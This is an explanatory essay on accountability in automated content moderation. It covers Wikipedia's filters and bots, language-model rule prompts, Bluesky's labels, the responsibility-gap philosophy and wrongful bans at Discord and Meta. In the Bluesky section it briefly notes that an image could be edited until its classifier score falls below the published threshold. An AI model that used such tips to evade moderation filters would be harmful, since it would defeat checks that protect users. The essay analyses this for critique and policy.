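Wikipedia is the most open of these, but de Laat thinks it is much less open than it looks. Anyone can edit an article, and the site keeps a public record of every change. Filters, bots and patrollers check new edits, but most contributors notice this only when someone reverses their work. De Laat calls Wikipedia a "Janus-faced institution", after the two-faced Roman god, because it invites everyone to contribute and then treats each contribution as suspect.

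Apart from the filters, most of this patrol consists of bots, browser extensions and other programs that volunteers run themselves, outside Wikipedia's servers. Geiger estimated that these programs together contain more lines of code than the software that runs the site.

Fewer people can use the more powerful tools. When de Laat was writing, Wikipedia had over 22 million registered users and about 1,400 active administrators. The administrators had given almost 5,000 other people the rollback button, which reverses a series of edits by the same person in one click. About 800 people could use Huggle and about 800 could use STiki, two programs that put suspicious edits in a queue. Only 10 to 20% of people who received such permissions kept using them for long, which would leave perhaps 80 to 160 regular users for each program.

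These patrollers seem to apply quite different standards. STiki chooses which edit a patroller sees next, so they can't pick out the easy cases. Some patrollers reversed as vandalism about 5% of the edits they saw, while others reversed 80 or 90%. De Laat takes the high figures as a sign that some people overuse the tool, which publishes daily rankings and can feel like a computer game. Some of the variation may have other causes, such as patrollers working at different times of day, but these are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

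The hierarchy itself seems less worrying. A careless patroller with rollback can do a lot of damage quickly, so it makes sense to ask for a record of good edits before granting it. Comparing 800 patrollers with 22 million registered users also exaggerates the exclusion, since many of those users hardly ever edit. De Laat accepts that the administrators couldn't have handled vandalism alone.

His stronger complaint is that people can't properly debate a system they don't understand. He had to join the patrol to find out how some of the tools behaved. He concedes that the secrecy is only partial, because Wikipedia documents many of its practices and editors discuss them, but the information is scattered over so many pages that mainly experienced editors find it.

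De Laat wants Wikipedia to tell people before they edit that bots and patrollers will check their work and sometimes make mistakes, and to ask for their consent. Anyone who refused could not contribute, so this would inform people more than it would give them a choice. Still, a newcomer who knew that a bot might wrongly delete a first edit would probably take the deletion less personally.

### Hiding a rule from people who would evade it

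Private filters pose the same dilemma as Discord's unpublished word lists. Secrecy stops vandals from working around a rule, but it also stops other people from checking whether the rule is fair. De Laat describes this dilemma for reputation scores, which rate editors by how well their past contributions have survived. If Wikipedia published the scores, editors would have an incentive to behave well and could object to a score they thought was wrong, but they could also inflate their scores, for example by splitting one contribution into several small edits. Secret scores would be harder to manipulate but would give editors no such incentive and no chance to object.

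Secrecy is most useful when people can obey the letter of a rule and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. If a filter blocks text that is more than 80% capitals, a vandal who knows this can add a few lower-case words and still post mostly in capitals. Publishing a throttle that allows one large deletion an hour weakens it much less. A vandal who keeps to the limit has to do less damage, unless he opens a second account.

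Wikipedia tries to make this distinction. Its guidelines call for hiding filters only where necessary, for instance when a persistent offender would study a public filter to get around it. Editors disagree about which filters qualify. In September 2021, an editor in *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9* objected to the number of private filters. The editor listed nine whose titles suggested they targeted everyday vandalism, and said there were dozens more. Many similar filters were already public.

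The objection shows that some debate is possible even about secret rules, since the filters' titles were enough to question the secrecy, though not to tell whether the filters blocked innocent edits. The noticeboard asks people to email a filter manager instead of discussing private filters in detail. The editor was considering applying to become a helper, which would have let them read the filters but not discuss the details in public.

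Wikipedia could also publish how many edits each private filter blocks and how many of those blocks turn out to be mistakes. Vandals would learn little from these figures, and other editors could see which filters needed attention.

### Rules written for a language model

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) doubt that policy-as-prompt solves much of this problem, even though a prompt is in ordinary language that members can read and argue about. Their position paper includes no experiment, so its predictions need checking against other evidence.

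One concern is that a model ranks the instructions it receives by their source. The developer's instructions come first, followed by those of businesses that build products with the model, and then those of the people using the products. If instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher-ranking ones. A community's rules therefore rank low when it writes them into a prompt, and the community may not be able to see the instructions that rank above them.

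Suppose a support forum lets people describe how they used to harm themselves, but the model's developer has instructed it to treat all such descriptions as dangerous. The model may then flag posts that the forum allows, and the moderators could rewrite their prompt many times without discovering why.

This matters only when the instructions conflict, and nobody knows how often that happens in moderation. Evidence from the Bluesky experiment by Majumdar and colleagues is mixed. Detailed rules greatly reduced flagging by general-purpose models, but Llama Guard still performed poorly with Bluesky's policy. A community can avoid a developer's hidden instructions by running a downloadable model on its own computer, but removing the effects of the developer's training is harder.

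Neumann and colleagues also expect members to lose expertise when a model applies the rules for them. Moderators learn what a rule means partly by deciding cases, and they use what they learn to improve the rule. De Laat similarly predicted that Wikipedia's patrollers would lose their tact and restraint as bots took over.

De Laat learned some restraint from a mistake he made while patrolling. He saw that an editor had deleted several paragraphs of an article without explanation, so he restored them. The editor protested that people had agreed on the deletion on the article's talk page, and De Laat apologised and undid his change. A bot might have made the same mistake, but its operator wouldn't necessarily have heard about it, and no patroller would have learned to check the talk page next time.

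Neither source measures whether people lose these skills. Moderators did more work in the study of 156 subreddits, which is evidence against the idea that they simply withdraw, but it doesn't show whether they became better or worse at interpreting rules.

*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for another way members can keep interpreting rules. Botender is a system for Discord in which members jointly write the instructions for a bot that runs on a language model. When a member proposes a change, the system generates imaginary situations and shows how the bot would respond. Members vote on the responses, discuss them and edit the instructions until enough members agree to adopt the change.

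The system chooses situations likely to reveal gaps in the instructions or disagreements among members. For the rule about capitals, it might show the bot scolding someone for posting "HAPPY BIRTHDAY", and members would have to decide whether they wanted that.

In an online experiment, participants found these situations more useful than ordinary test cases for improving a bot and for revealing differences of opinion. Kuo and colleagues then tried Botender on six Discord servers for five days, and members used it to adapt bots to their own communities. The trial was too short to show whether people would lose their judgement over a year of automated moderation. It is also only indirect evidence about enforcing rules, because Botender is meant for community bots in general. But it suggests that members can discuss what a rule means before the software applies it, instead of learning only from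 individual cases afterwards.

Another prediction is that communities will reword their rules to suit the model. Moderators would add phrases to prevent misreadings and might have to revise them whenever the developer released a new version. This is quite likely, given how much the detailed rules reduced flagging in the Bluesky experiment. Rewording isn't always bad, since a sentence such as "friendly teasing is allowed" also helps new members.

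Problems start when the wording members see differs from what the model receives. Neumann and colleagues note that moderators may keep their prompts secret because they worry about evasion. Members could then spend weeks negotiating a public guideline while the software enforces something else.

### What outsiders learned about Bluesky

Even when people can't read all of a platform's rules, they can learn a lot from its decisions. Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderation service applies. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes almost 10.7 million of these labels on posts from 2025.

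The record doesn't show whether a person or a program applied a label, so the researchers measured how long each label took to appear. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn", 8.4 days for "rude" and 10.8 days for "threat". They concluded that software applied most of the fast labels and that people were involved in the slow ones.

Bluesky's own transparency report mostly agreed, with one discrepancy. The label for sexual drawings and other art had a median delay of 10.8 days, but the company reported applying none of these labels manually. Bluesky had explained in an earlier report that it mostly applied this label after artists appealed against a wrong automatic one. People outside the company could notice the discrepancy only because of the public record.

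The researchers also judged 1,000 labelled posts themselves and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. They agreed with every "porn" label in the sample but only 51% of the "rude" ones. The second figure probably understates how often Bluesky's moderators were right, because nearly all the posts labelled rude were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The researchers found 27 unsafe posts in a random sample of 1,000, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22%. Majumdar and colleagues found a recall of 12%, but with so few unsafe posts, the difference amounts to about three posts. The six labelled posts all carried labels that Bluesky mainly applies automatically.

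Bluesky had also published some of its code, so the researchers could investigate why the software missed things. Hive, which supplies Bluesky's image classifier, scores each image for about a hundred visual features, and Bluesky's code converts some of those scores into labels. For example, it applies the "self-harm" label if the relevant score is at least 0.96. The researchers ran 336 labelled images through Hive and the published code, which flagged 311 of them. This suggested that the code largely reflected how Bluesky was labelling images.

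They then collected 336 similar images that Bluesky had not labelled. The published code also missed 36 unsafe images among them. In 22 cases, a relevant score was fairly high but below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given a high score for a feature that none of Bluesky's rules used. A critic could therefore suggest lowering a particular threshold or adding a particular rule, which is more useful than a general complaint about moderation.

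Hive's model is proprietary, however, so the researchers could see its scores but not how it produced them. Bluesky published the code in 2024 and may have changed its rules since.

Someone who wanted to evade the filter could use the researchers' method, editing an image until its self-harm score fell below 0.96. The study didn't measure whether anyone does this, so it shows the benefits of publishing the code much better than the harms.

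The record also showed what labels mean in practice. Bluesky defines "intolerant" as discrimination against protected groups, but many posts with this label mocked Donald Trump and his supporters. Some posts labelled as self-harm contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had shared to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. The software had probably reacted to the scars.

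Bluesky also lets readers override some decisions. They can choose whether a label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing, and subscribe to labelling services that other people run. This helps a reader who thinks Bluesky is too strict, but not an author whose post is wrongly labelled, because the label may still hide it from other readers. Readers also can't adjust the separate services that Bluesky runs to comply with national laws. These services don't publish definitions of their labels, although they had applied only 115 labels in total, in Germany, Turkey and Brazil.

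### Letting members make the rules

PolicyKit is open-source software that lets an online community decide for itself how to make decisions. It distinguishes between an action, which is something a member wants to do, and a procedure, which determines whether the action may go ahead. Suppose the members of a chat server have agreed that a random jury must approve any new rule:

1. A member proposes a rule that blocks messages consisting mostly of capitals.
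2. PolicyKit checks the community's existing policies and finds that the proposal needs a jury.
3. It selects the jurors, asks them to vote and counts the votes.
4. If the jury approves, PolicyKit puts the rule into effect and starts checking messages against it.

The procedure is itself a policy, so the community can replace the jury with a vote of all members or a group of elected moderators. The software automates enforcement, but people still have to decide whether to adopt the rule.

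But someone has to write these policies in the programming language Python, which again gives programmers an advantage. Wang and colleagues built Pika to remove this obstacle. Users choose actions and procedures in a web form, and Pika turns their choices into code that PolicyKit can run.

To test Pika, the researchers asked ten non-programmers with experience running communities to use it to write policies for two scenarios. Seven programmers did the same tasks and also wrote one of the policies in code. The non-programmers using Pika were about 2.5 times as fast as the programmers writing code. They could also express most of the policies they came up with themselves. The test was small and used set tasks. It shows that people without technical skills can write working policies, but not that a community would agree on good ones.

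*PolicyCraft* (2024) tested a system in which students in two university courses proposed, criticised and revised course policies by discussing and voting on specific cases. For a policy on late work, a case might be a student who misses a deadline because of a broken laptop. Students who used the system reached greater consensus and produced better-supported policies than students whose software didn't help them use cases.

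Agreement is probably easier to reach in a university course than in a forum of strangers, many of whom won't bother to vote on a filter. A random jury reduces the work, since most members can ignore most proposals. But none of these trials shows what happens when members overrule the people who run a community. An administrator who dislikes a jury's decision can presumably still uninstall the software.

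## Who answers for a wrong decision

Someone who loses an account by mistake usually wants it back and wants to know what happened. They may also want whoever was at fault to admit it. A moderator who made the decision alone could do all of this. When software is involved, the remedy, explanation and admission may have to come from several people, each of whom can blame the others. If nobody has to explain, justify or repair the decision, there is an accountability gap.

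### Six contributors to one ban

On a hypothetical recipe-sharing site for home cooks, a member called Ruth tells an old friend in a thread about bread, "Touch my sourdough starter and I will end you." Software classifies the comment as a threat and suspends her account, and a moderator then makes the suspension permanent. At least six people or companies had a part in the ban.

| Contributor | What they did | What they knew | What they controlled |
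|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writer | Wrote that anyone who threatens a member gets a permanent ban | That friends joke like this | The wording and the penalty |
| Data labellers | Marked similar sentences as threats | The sentences, but not the conversations around them or the penalty | Their own labels |
| Model developer | Trained a general-purpose model on those labels | Its average error rate, but not who would use it | The training and the advice on how to use the model |
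| Vendor | Sold the model as a moderation service | That other customers had complained about jokes | What it told the site, and the default threshold |
| The site's engineer | Kept the default threshold and let the software suspend accounts | That nobody had tested the model on the site's own comments | The threshold and what happened above it |
| Moderator | Confirmed the ban | The comment, and the rest of the thread if she opened it | This one ban |

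In this case, knowledge and control were split among different parties. The vendor knew the most about jokes but never saw Ruth's comment. The labellers saw hundreds of such comments but did not know that their labels would close accounts. The moderator could have saved Ruth's account by clicking a different button, but she could not stop the software from flagging the next joke.

### Cause, blame, explanation and repair

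The question of who is "responsible" for the ban combines four separate questions: who caused it, who is to blame for it, who must explain it and who must put it right.

All six contributors helped cause the ban, but blame requires more than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, under most philosophical accounts a person is to blame only if they had some control over the outcome, could have known that harm might follow, and were free to act differently. The labellers could not have known that harm might follow. The vendor meets all three conditions if it kept quiet about the complaints. The engineer, who could have tested the model on a few hundred old comments, also meets them. The moderator's share of the blame depends a lot on whether she had ten seconds or ten minutes to decide.

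The site can restore Ruth's account before anyone settles who is to blame, and it should do so even if everyone acted reasonably. It should also explain the ban, because it chose the system and Ruth has no dealings with the vendor. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) draw a similar line in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* between being accountable, which means answering for a harm, and being liable, which means compensating the victim. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so overlook the duty to answer.

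Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) also argue that there are several responsibility gaps, with different causes. Besides a gap in culpability, they describe gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns whether the people who build and use a system do enough to prevent harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the site sent Ruth $50 and no explanation, it would repair some of the harm, but she still wouldn't know whether she would lose her account again over her next joke.

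### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since applied her analysis of these barriers to machine learning.

"Many hands" means that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell whose contribution did the damage. Companies divide the work among teams, the teams reuse other people's software, and programs can fail when they interact with one another or with the hardware. The classic case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes, and each might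 have been harmless without the others.

Machine learning increases the number of parties involved, because a company may adapt a model that another trained on data that somebody else collected. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a solvable technical problem.

The barrier Nissenbaum called "bugs" is the habit of treating errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is at fault. Better testing tools can make a once excusable error negligent, but machine learning has the opposite effect, because even a good classifier makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that they never promised more than 94%. If critics reject this excuse, the developers can call the individual mistake a bug, and if critics reject that too, the developers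 can go back to the error rate. The recipe site could excuse Ruth's ban in the same way, although a person decided how many wrongful bans were acceptable.

People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet causes the injury but doesn't intend anything. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), which records a wave of wrongful bans at Discord, lists the "Discord account enforcement system" among the alleged developers and deployers of the software, although that system is itself software.

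Somebody is still responsible for Ruth's ban even if the platform blames an unlucky random seed. That person decided to let one version of the model suspend people without checking whether equally accurate versions would have made different decisions.

Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for the harm those products do, usually in terms of service that few people read. Some also refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, saying they are trade secrets. Because of this barrier, Ruth might know exactly which company was at fault and still have no way to hold it liable.

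### Matthias on machines that learn

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide or protect people who have done something wrong. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that with some machines there may be no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
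2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control as long as the machine works as the manual describes. If the brakes fail without warning, people stop blaming the operator and look to the manufacturer.
3. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its operator nor its manufacturer could have predicted, even in principle.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.
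5. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

This explains a case that Nissenbaum's barriers don't. A programmer might write a forum's policy, label the data, train the model and run it alone, using code with no faults. The programmer doesn't blame the computer and offers to pay for any damage. If the model still learns to treat a harmless phrase as a threat, for reasons that no reasonable test would have revealed, it seems harsh to blame the programmer.

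The claim about prediction is weaker for moderation than it sounds. Many classifiers stop learning before installation, so the operator can test them first. A test can show roughly how many people like Ruth the software will ban, even if it can't show that Ruth will be one of them. An operator who expects nine wrongful bans in every hundred can hardly claim that one was unforeseeable. So Matthias's argument covers only surprising kinds of error, not the ordinary false positives that account for most complaints about moderation.

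He also thought that the manufacturer and operator could not fairly be liable for unpredictable behaviour. This doesn't follow as easily. Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they could have foreseen, but there are good reasons to make a company repair harm it didn't foresee, since otherwise the victim bears the whole loss from a system the company profits from.

### Elish on the nearest human

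Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, and this protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disengaged and left a confused crew to fly the plane.

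On the recipe site, this would be the moderator. If Ruth complains loudly enough, the site can reprimand the moderator for confirming the ban, announce that it has dealt with the problem, and leave the threshold where it was. Cooper and colleagues describe manufacturers doing something similar when they accuse users of misusing a product whose interface was unclear or misleading. Their example is Tesla's response to accidents involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

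Nissenbaum and Matthias mainly explain why there might be too little blame, while Elish explains how there can be plenty of blame and still no improvement, because the people who could change the system aren't the ones blamed.

### The case that there is no gap

Some philosophers think that the responsibility gap is an illusion. They argue that software has no right to act on its own account. It bans people only because a person or company uses it for that purpose, and whoever does so accepts responsibility in advance for its decisions, including those they couldn't predict. Similarly, people hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite even though the owner couldn't predict whom the dog would bite.

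Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that a person's social relation with a bot is, so far, a relation with the people who design or deploy it, although he thinks generative AI may complicate this. Other sceptics go further and argue that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm.

The sceptics seem right that operators owe explanation and repair to people their software wrongly bans. They chose to let software ban people, which is reason enough to hold them answerable even if no one could have predicted the particular mistake. The argument is less convincing about blame. An operator who tested the model carefully, chose a cautious threshold and hired enough moderators deserves less criticism than one who took none of these precautions, though both chose to deploy the software.

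Unless a particular person has to reply to Ruth, six partly responsible people can also leave her as badly off as none, because each can refer her to the next. The sceptics may therefore be right that there is no gap in principle, while a gap persists in practice. Matthias himself seems to have moved some way towards this practical concern. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That problem has more to do with power than with the unpredictability of machines.

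### Bot operators on Wikipedia

Wikipedia comes close to putting the sceptics' view into practice. Under its bot policy, operators are responsible for their bots' edits and are expected to answer questions promptly and civilly. An editor with a complaint doesn't have to find out who wrote which line of code. The operators of HagermanBot and Cyberbot II both dealt with complaints themselves.

Those bots followed rules their programmers wrote. ClueBot NG is a harder test because, as de Laat notes, it is a neural network. Nobody, including the many volunteers who labelled its examples, could have predicted each of its millions of reversals. If unpredictability alone created an accountability gap, there should be one here.

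There is no accountability gap in repairing a wrong decision, because anyone can undo the bot's edit without first proving that somebody was at fault. There is a small gap in explaining the decision. The operators can say what rate of false positives they accept and how they chose the threshold, but they probably can't say why the network gave a particular edit a high score. They can answer for the decision to use the bot even where they can't account for everything it does.

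Wikipedia's system works partly because little is at stake. An editor can undo a bot's mistaken reversal with a click, whereas someone who loses an account for two months may lose touch with friends or miss work. Wikipedia's bot operators are also easy to find, and the community can withdraw its permission for a bot, a power that a company's users don't have over its moderation software.

### A learned model bought from a vendor

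When a platform buys its model from another company, each company can explain only part of a decision. Bluesky can explain why it set the threshold for its self-harm label at 0.96. Only its supplier, Hive, could explain why the 1863 photograph of a man's scarred back might score that high, and the person who posted the photograph is not Hive's customer.

On the sceptics' view, Bluesky chose Hive and so must answer for the label. That settles who must repair the mistake, since Bluesky can remove the label whatever Hive does. But Bluesky can't fully explain the mistake unless Hive cooperates. A platform that buys a model should therefore contract for terms such as test results in its users' languages, notice of any change to the model, and a right to have errors investigated. Without such terms, the platform can't fulfil its duty to explain errors.

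Cooper and colleagues suggest auditing each stage of a model's development, not only the finished system, so that investigators can trace a harm to the stage where it began. They also favour strict liability for harms to which many people contribute. Under strict liability, a victim gets compensation without proving that anyone was at fault, and the party best placed to prevent the harm pays.

For a wrongful ban, that party is usually the platform, because it sets the threshold and the penalty. If the model was defective, the platform can try to recover the money from the vendor, and it is much better placed to do so than Ruth. But strict liability could be ruinous for volunteers. Someone who runs a free forum for 300 cooks might stop moderating altogether if one bad ban could lead to a claim for damages. Strict liability makes more sense for large companies, while volunteers could reasonably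 owe only a prompt reversal and an honest explanation.

### Discord's wrongful bans

In July 2026, Discord announced that its safety systems had wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts since May. Its support team explained the fault in a thread on X, which donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, reposted on the forum Tildes. By Discord's account, the system was supposed to work like this:

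1. Software compares an uploaded image with known harmful material and flags it if the two are similar enough.
2. Discord temporarily stops the user from uploading anything else.
3. A member of the Trust and Safety team looks at the image.
4. If the image is harmless, the user can upload again.

A bug caused the system to ban accounts at the second step instead of pausing their uploads. The same bug kept the bans in place after staff reviewed the accounts and correctly cleared them.

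According to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the controversy over the fault began when a user posted on X that Discord was permanently banning people for images of square grids, such as chessboards and the inventory screen in the game Minecraft. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) recounts the user's report that Discord had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material. By then about 200 people had lost their accounts in a single weekend.

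Discord's support team counted around 8,200 mistakenly banned accounts from May until the previous week, plus the 200 from the weekend. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's co-founder and chief technology officer, gave a slightly lower figure of about 8,000 plus 200 in an apology quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. He said only the 200 or so weekend bans involved grid-like images, such as the chessboards that dominated the news coverage, while the others involved "other benign images".

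Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, and the bans affected about one in 24,000 of them. Each of those users lost an account because software had wrongly matched an image to harmful material, yet their share would look negligible in a report on the system's accuracy.

The bans resulted from a false match, which Discord knew to expect, and a fault in the code that carried out the penalty. Discord called the fault a bug, but not quite in the way Nissenbaum feared, since it also admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner. Dellinger notes that the company seemed to avoid calling the system "AI", although many of the users who complained called it that. The label matters less for accountability than it might seem, because Discord ran the system either way. The bans lasted because of an ordinary programming error that nobody noticed, so Matthias's argument about learning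 machines isn't needed to explain them.

Discord explained the mechanism fairly clearly, and an executive apologized under his own name. But the company did so only after complaints had spread, and outsiders couldn't check its account. In the thread, Discord didn't explain why grids matched harmful material or why staff who had cleared thousands of accounts failed to notice that the bans remained. This falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody with the power to impose consequences could require Discord to answer.

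Discord announced that it had restored every affected account, but Windows Central reports that a community note on X, a correction written by other users, disputed this. The support team invited anyone who still had trouble to reply to the thread. It promised better safeguards but didn't describe them or mention compensation. After a different wave of false bans, set off by an announcement in the game Marvel Rivals, Discord gave the affected users three months of Nitro, its paid subscription, according to TechIssuesToday.

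Some errors would be harder to repair than a mistaken ban, which Discord can reverse in seconds. donn points out that under European Union proposals for scanning private messages, a false match could also lead to a police report, which Discord can't erase.

### When a human reviewer makes a difference

Discord told users that a staff member "always reviews flagged content before any action is taken". This wasn't quite true even in the intended design, because the pause on uploads came before the review. With the bug, a person looked at the case but could not affect the outcome.

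Review can be nominal even when the button works. The moderator on the recipe site can protect Ruth only if she can see the whole thread, has time to read it, and can reject the software's recommendation without getting into trouble for slowing down the queue. She also has to be willing to disagree with the recommendation, and people often aren't.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two American ships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but they deferred to the Vincennes because their captains assumed that its sophisticated Aegis tracking system had given its crew better information.

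People can also trust a machine too little. A Therac-25 operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patients' safety, that she tended to ignore them and failed to notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose. A moderator whose software raises hundreds of false alarms a day could easily develop the same habit and dismiss a real threat.

These accidents show that deference and distrust can be disastrous, but not how common they are among moderators. In the Wikipedia study by TeBlunthuis and colleagues, which is closer to the subject, a "likely damaging" flag nearly tripled the chance that someone reversed a registered editor's work. Some of this increase probably comes from attention rather than deference, since a flag leads volunteers to look at edits they would otherwise have skipped. Still, the effect is large for people who were free to ignore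 the flag. But reviewers don't always defer, as Officer Silva's rejections in Modesto showed.

A site can't easily tell from ordinary statistics whether a moderator is really reviewing the bans that software proposes. If the software proposes 1,000 bans and 90 are wrong, a moderator who approves every one without reading it is right 91% of the time. A moderator who approves 990 has caught at most 10 of the 90 mistakes, so at least 80 innocent people lose their accounts with a human's approval. The site could find out by slipping in cases where it already knows the user is innocent and counting how many the moderator clears.

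A moderator who passes such a test can explain her decision to Ruth and restore the account, which closes much of the gap for that ban. She still can't answer for the threshold, the penalty or the vendor's silence about jokes. If the site presents her as responsible for all of these, it is using her as a moral crumple zone, and somebody with authority over the system needs to answer for them instead.

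That person also has to check that the reviewers' decisions take effect. At Discord, comparing the accounts staff had cleared with those still banned could have exposed the fault in May.

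## Notice, reasons and appeal

When software bans someone by mistake, that person usually knows before the company does. An appeal is supposed to let them give their side to someone who can reverse the ban. It can also alert the company to a fault that has probably led to other mistaken bans.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

Ruth, the member of the hypothetical recipe site, lost her account for jokingly threatening an old friend over her sourdough starter. To contest the ban, she needs:

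1. notice that the site has closed her account, and whether for a week or for good;
2. the rule she supposedly broke and the comment that broke it;
3. a chance to add context, such as the rest of the thread or a word from her friend;
4. a reviewer who looks at the case afresh and has the power to reverse the ban;
5. repair if she wins, which means getting her account and recipes back and clearing the "threat" from her record, so that it doesn't count against her next time.

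The later items are of little use without the earlier ones. If the site tells Ruth only that she broke its rules, she may guess wrong and use her appeal to defend a harsh lasagne review that had nothing to do with the decision. If the appeal form has no space for an explanation, the reviewer has only the sentence that the software assessed, and little reason to reach a different conclusion.

Notice matters most for penalties that people can't see. If a platform closes Ruth's account, she will find out the next time she tries to log in. But some platforms also use shadow bans, where they make an account or its posts harder to find without telling the owner. Ruth could go on posting for months, wondering why people had lost interest in her bread.

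### Citron's argument from welfare offices

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, explained how automation can leave an appeal with little substance, long before most platforms had appeals. The paper was about American government agencies, which must give people notice and an opportunity to be heard. By 2008, software was already ending people's food stamps and health coverage, identifying parents who supposedly owed child support, and putting travellers on the no-fly list.

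The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each small decision, so nobody could retrace how the computer had reached its result, even at a hearing. Poor notice discouraged some people from asking for a hearing and left others with little to say at one. Hearing officers also tended to assume that the computer was right.

An expert witness might have persuaded them otherwise, but experts are expensive. American courts use a test from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, to decide how much procedure someone is entitled to. The test weighs the likely benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Citron thought an expert examination of the software would usually fail this test, because the cost comes all at once while the benefit builds up over many cases.

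Suppose that examining the program costs $30,000 and the person at the hearing stands to lose $3,000 in benefits. The examination would cost too much for that case alone, but if the same fault has deprived 400 people of $3,000 each, finding it is worth $1.2 million to them. Citron proposed relying less on each claimant to prove that the system is faulty and more on officials who investigate its quality themselves.

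Constitutional due process binds governments, so Facebook's users can't invoke it against Facebook. Losing a social media account is also usually less serious than losing food stamps. But in both cases, investigating one error can prevent others. If someone at the recipe site investigates Ruth's ban properly, they may discover that the software mistakes affectionate threats for real ones, and spare everyone else who jokes that way. If they only restore her account, the next person banned for such a joke will have to appeal from scratch.

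### Meta's account bans

In 2025 and 2026, many people said that Meta had closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts for things they hadn't done. Megan Conte, who teaches history at a Canadian high school, lost her Instagram account over alleged "child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity". According to The Independent's *Meta forced to apologize after teacher's account is banned*, she took several days to reach a person at Meta, and doing so didn't restore her account. Meta later apologised. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, February 2026) describes four more account holders, in the Chicago area, who denied similar accusations. One had lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

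Notices like these at least name a rule. They are still very hard to answer unless they also identify the post, because an innocent person doesn't know which picture to explain.

An appeal could also go unanswered. CTV News' *Albertans among users frustrated over suspended Instagram accounts* describes Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ who appealed at once and was told he would have an answer in one or two days, but had heard nothing after about 130 days.

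In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation into what followed. Months after the announcement, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including people who did this work. One user in the investigation, Camille Hanson, ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, it replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

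Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until a newspaper intervened.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools catch 10% more violations than its human moderators and get 13% fewer cases wrong. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

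The new tools may well be more accurate, but they could still make more mistakes in total if Meta uses them to check more accounts. If staff would make 100 mistakes on a set of accounts, the new tools would make 87. If the tools are cheap enough for Meta to check twice as many accounts, they would make 174. Roberts's reply also concerns the original decisions more than the appeals. Even if an old tool banned Hanson, Meta then reviewed her appeal and rejected it.

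Karadeglija (2026) reported a more recent case for The Canadian Press in *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*. Meta had permanently shut down the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman, without warning. She lost 20 years of memories and could find only AI chatbots to talk to. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on this report and one by CBC News, adds that the accounts closed on 24 September 2026 and that Ault stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Within minutes of pressing the appeal button, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

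Ault got only the first of the five things on Ruth's list. When The Canadian Press asked Meta about the case, the company pointed to a blog post about its support services, including its AI assistant.

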